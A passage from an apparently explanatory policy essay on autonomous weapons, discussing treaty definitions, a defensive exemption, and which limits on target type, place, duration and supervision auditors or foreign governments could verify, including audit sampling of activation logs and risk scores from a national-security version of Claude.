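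The convention's expert group has used a broader description. Its 2025 draft described an autonomous weapon roughly as one that can identify or select a target and engage it without human intervention in those tasks. This description does not distinguish between defence and attack, so it would seem to cover Phalanx in automatic mode. Weapons that fit it would not necessarily be banned. The group's 2023 report recommended limits on the types of target and on the duration, area and scale of an operation, and a ship's gun that fires only at incoming missiles could meet them fairly easily. They would be harder to meet for an orbital interceptor that stays active for years over most of the world.

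If a treaty exempted "defensive systems", governments would have a reason to call their weapons defensive. They would gain nothing from the label if the treaty covered these systems and permitted only those within agreed limits.

The delay favours countries that are already building such weapons, because the weapons they field by 2028 will influence what they are willing to give up. Some observers and former officers therefore suggest negotiating outside the convention. The countries that banned anti-personnel mines in 1997 negotiated their treaty this way, but the United States, Russia and China never joined it. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons might discourage their use more widely, but it would probably not bind the countries most likely to put interceptors in orbit.

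### Which limits anyone could check

Limiting permission for autonomy to missile defence helps only if someone can check whether the military has kept to the limit. A domestic auditor with the right clearance could read software, orders and records, but a foreign government can usually see only the equipment and where it is.

| Limit | What an auditor could check | What a foreign government could see | How a military could get round it |
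|---|---|---|---|
| Target type | Software, firing records and what the weapon can physically hit | The kind of weapon, but seldom its software | Reprogram the weapon |
| Place | Recorded positions and permitted firing zones | Fixed sites, ships and orbits | Widen the zones |
| Duration | The time of each change of mode | Very little | Renew the permission repeatedly |
| Supervision | Staffing, drills and the number of vetoes | Very little | Give one person too many weapons to watch |
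| Purpose | Orders and commanders' explanations | Official statements | Describe an attack as defence |

Purpose is the least reliable way to limit a permission for autonomy. A base can defend itself against drones by shooting them down, by destroying the lorry that launched them or by killing the people who control them. A commander could honestly call all three defensive, yet only the first resembles intercepting a missile. Trump's order for Golden Dome already includes means to defeat missiles before launch, so a permission for "missile defence" might be taken to cover attacks on launchers inside another country.

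Target type is the best limit on permission when the weapon's construction enforces it. An interceptor that can home only on objects in space cannot attack a soldier, whatever its software does, although it may be able to hit a satellite. Guns, lasers and armed drones can attack more types of target. The laser that protects Michael's sleeping soldiers might be able to damage a vehicle on the ground after a software change. Nothing physical restricts a general-purpose AI model to missile defence, so permission to use one for that purpose needs much closer monitoring than permission to use a purpose-built interceptor.

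A limit on where weapons may be is fairly easy to check for a ship or a battery, but not for a satellite that circles the Earth every 90 minutes or so. For orbital interceptors, a limit on where the targets may be would be more useful. Software could enforce that limit, and an auditor could test the software, but other countries would have to take the result on trust.

Checking limits on duration and supervision requires good records. If a system automatically logged every change of mode and who was on watch, an auditor could check a random sample instead of reading all the logs. If one activation in 20 broke the rules, a random sample of 59 activation records would have about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one violation (1 − 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.95). This calculation works only if the logs are complete and the crew cannot edit them. Even complete logs cannot show whether the person on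 watch had time to think, so auditors would also need to see how crews perform in drills that include machine errors.

The contract with Anthropic shows how such records could help. The version of Claude built for national security customers gives prompts a risk score, which Anthropic cannot see. An independent official with access to the scores could have checked whether a missile-defence exception was being used for other purposes, without giving Anthropic any say in operations. This would have partly addressed both Michael's concern about a company veto and Anthropic's concern about how the military would use its product.

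At home, the most dependable permission would name the targets and the area instead of relying on the word "defence". It would also make the weapon or its software enforce those limits, and require records of when the weapon was active and who was supervising it. Much less is possible between rival countries. Radars and telescopes could help other governments count American interceptors in orbit, but could not show what the software would fire at or whether a person was supervising it.
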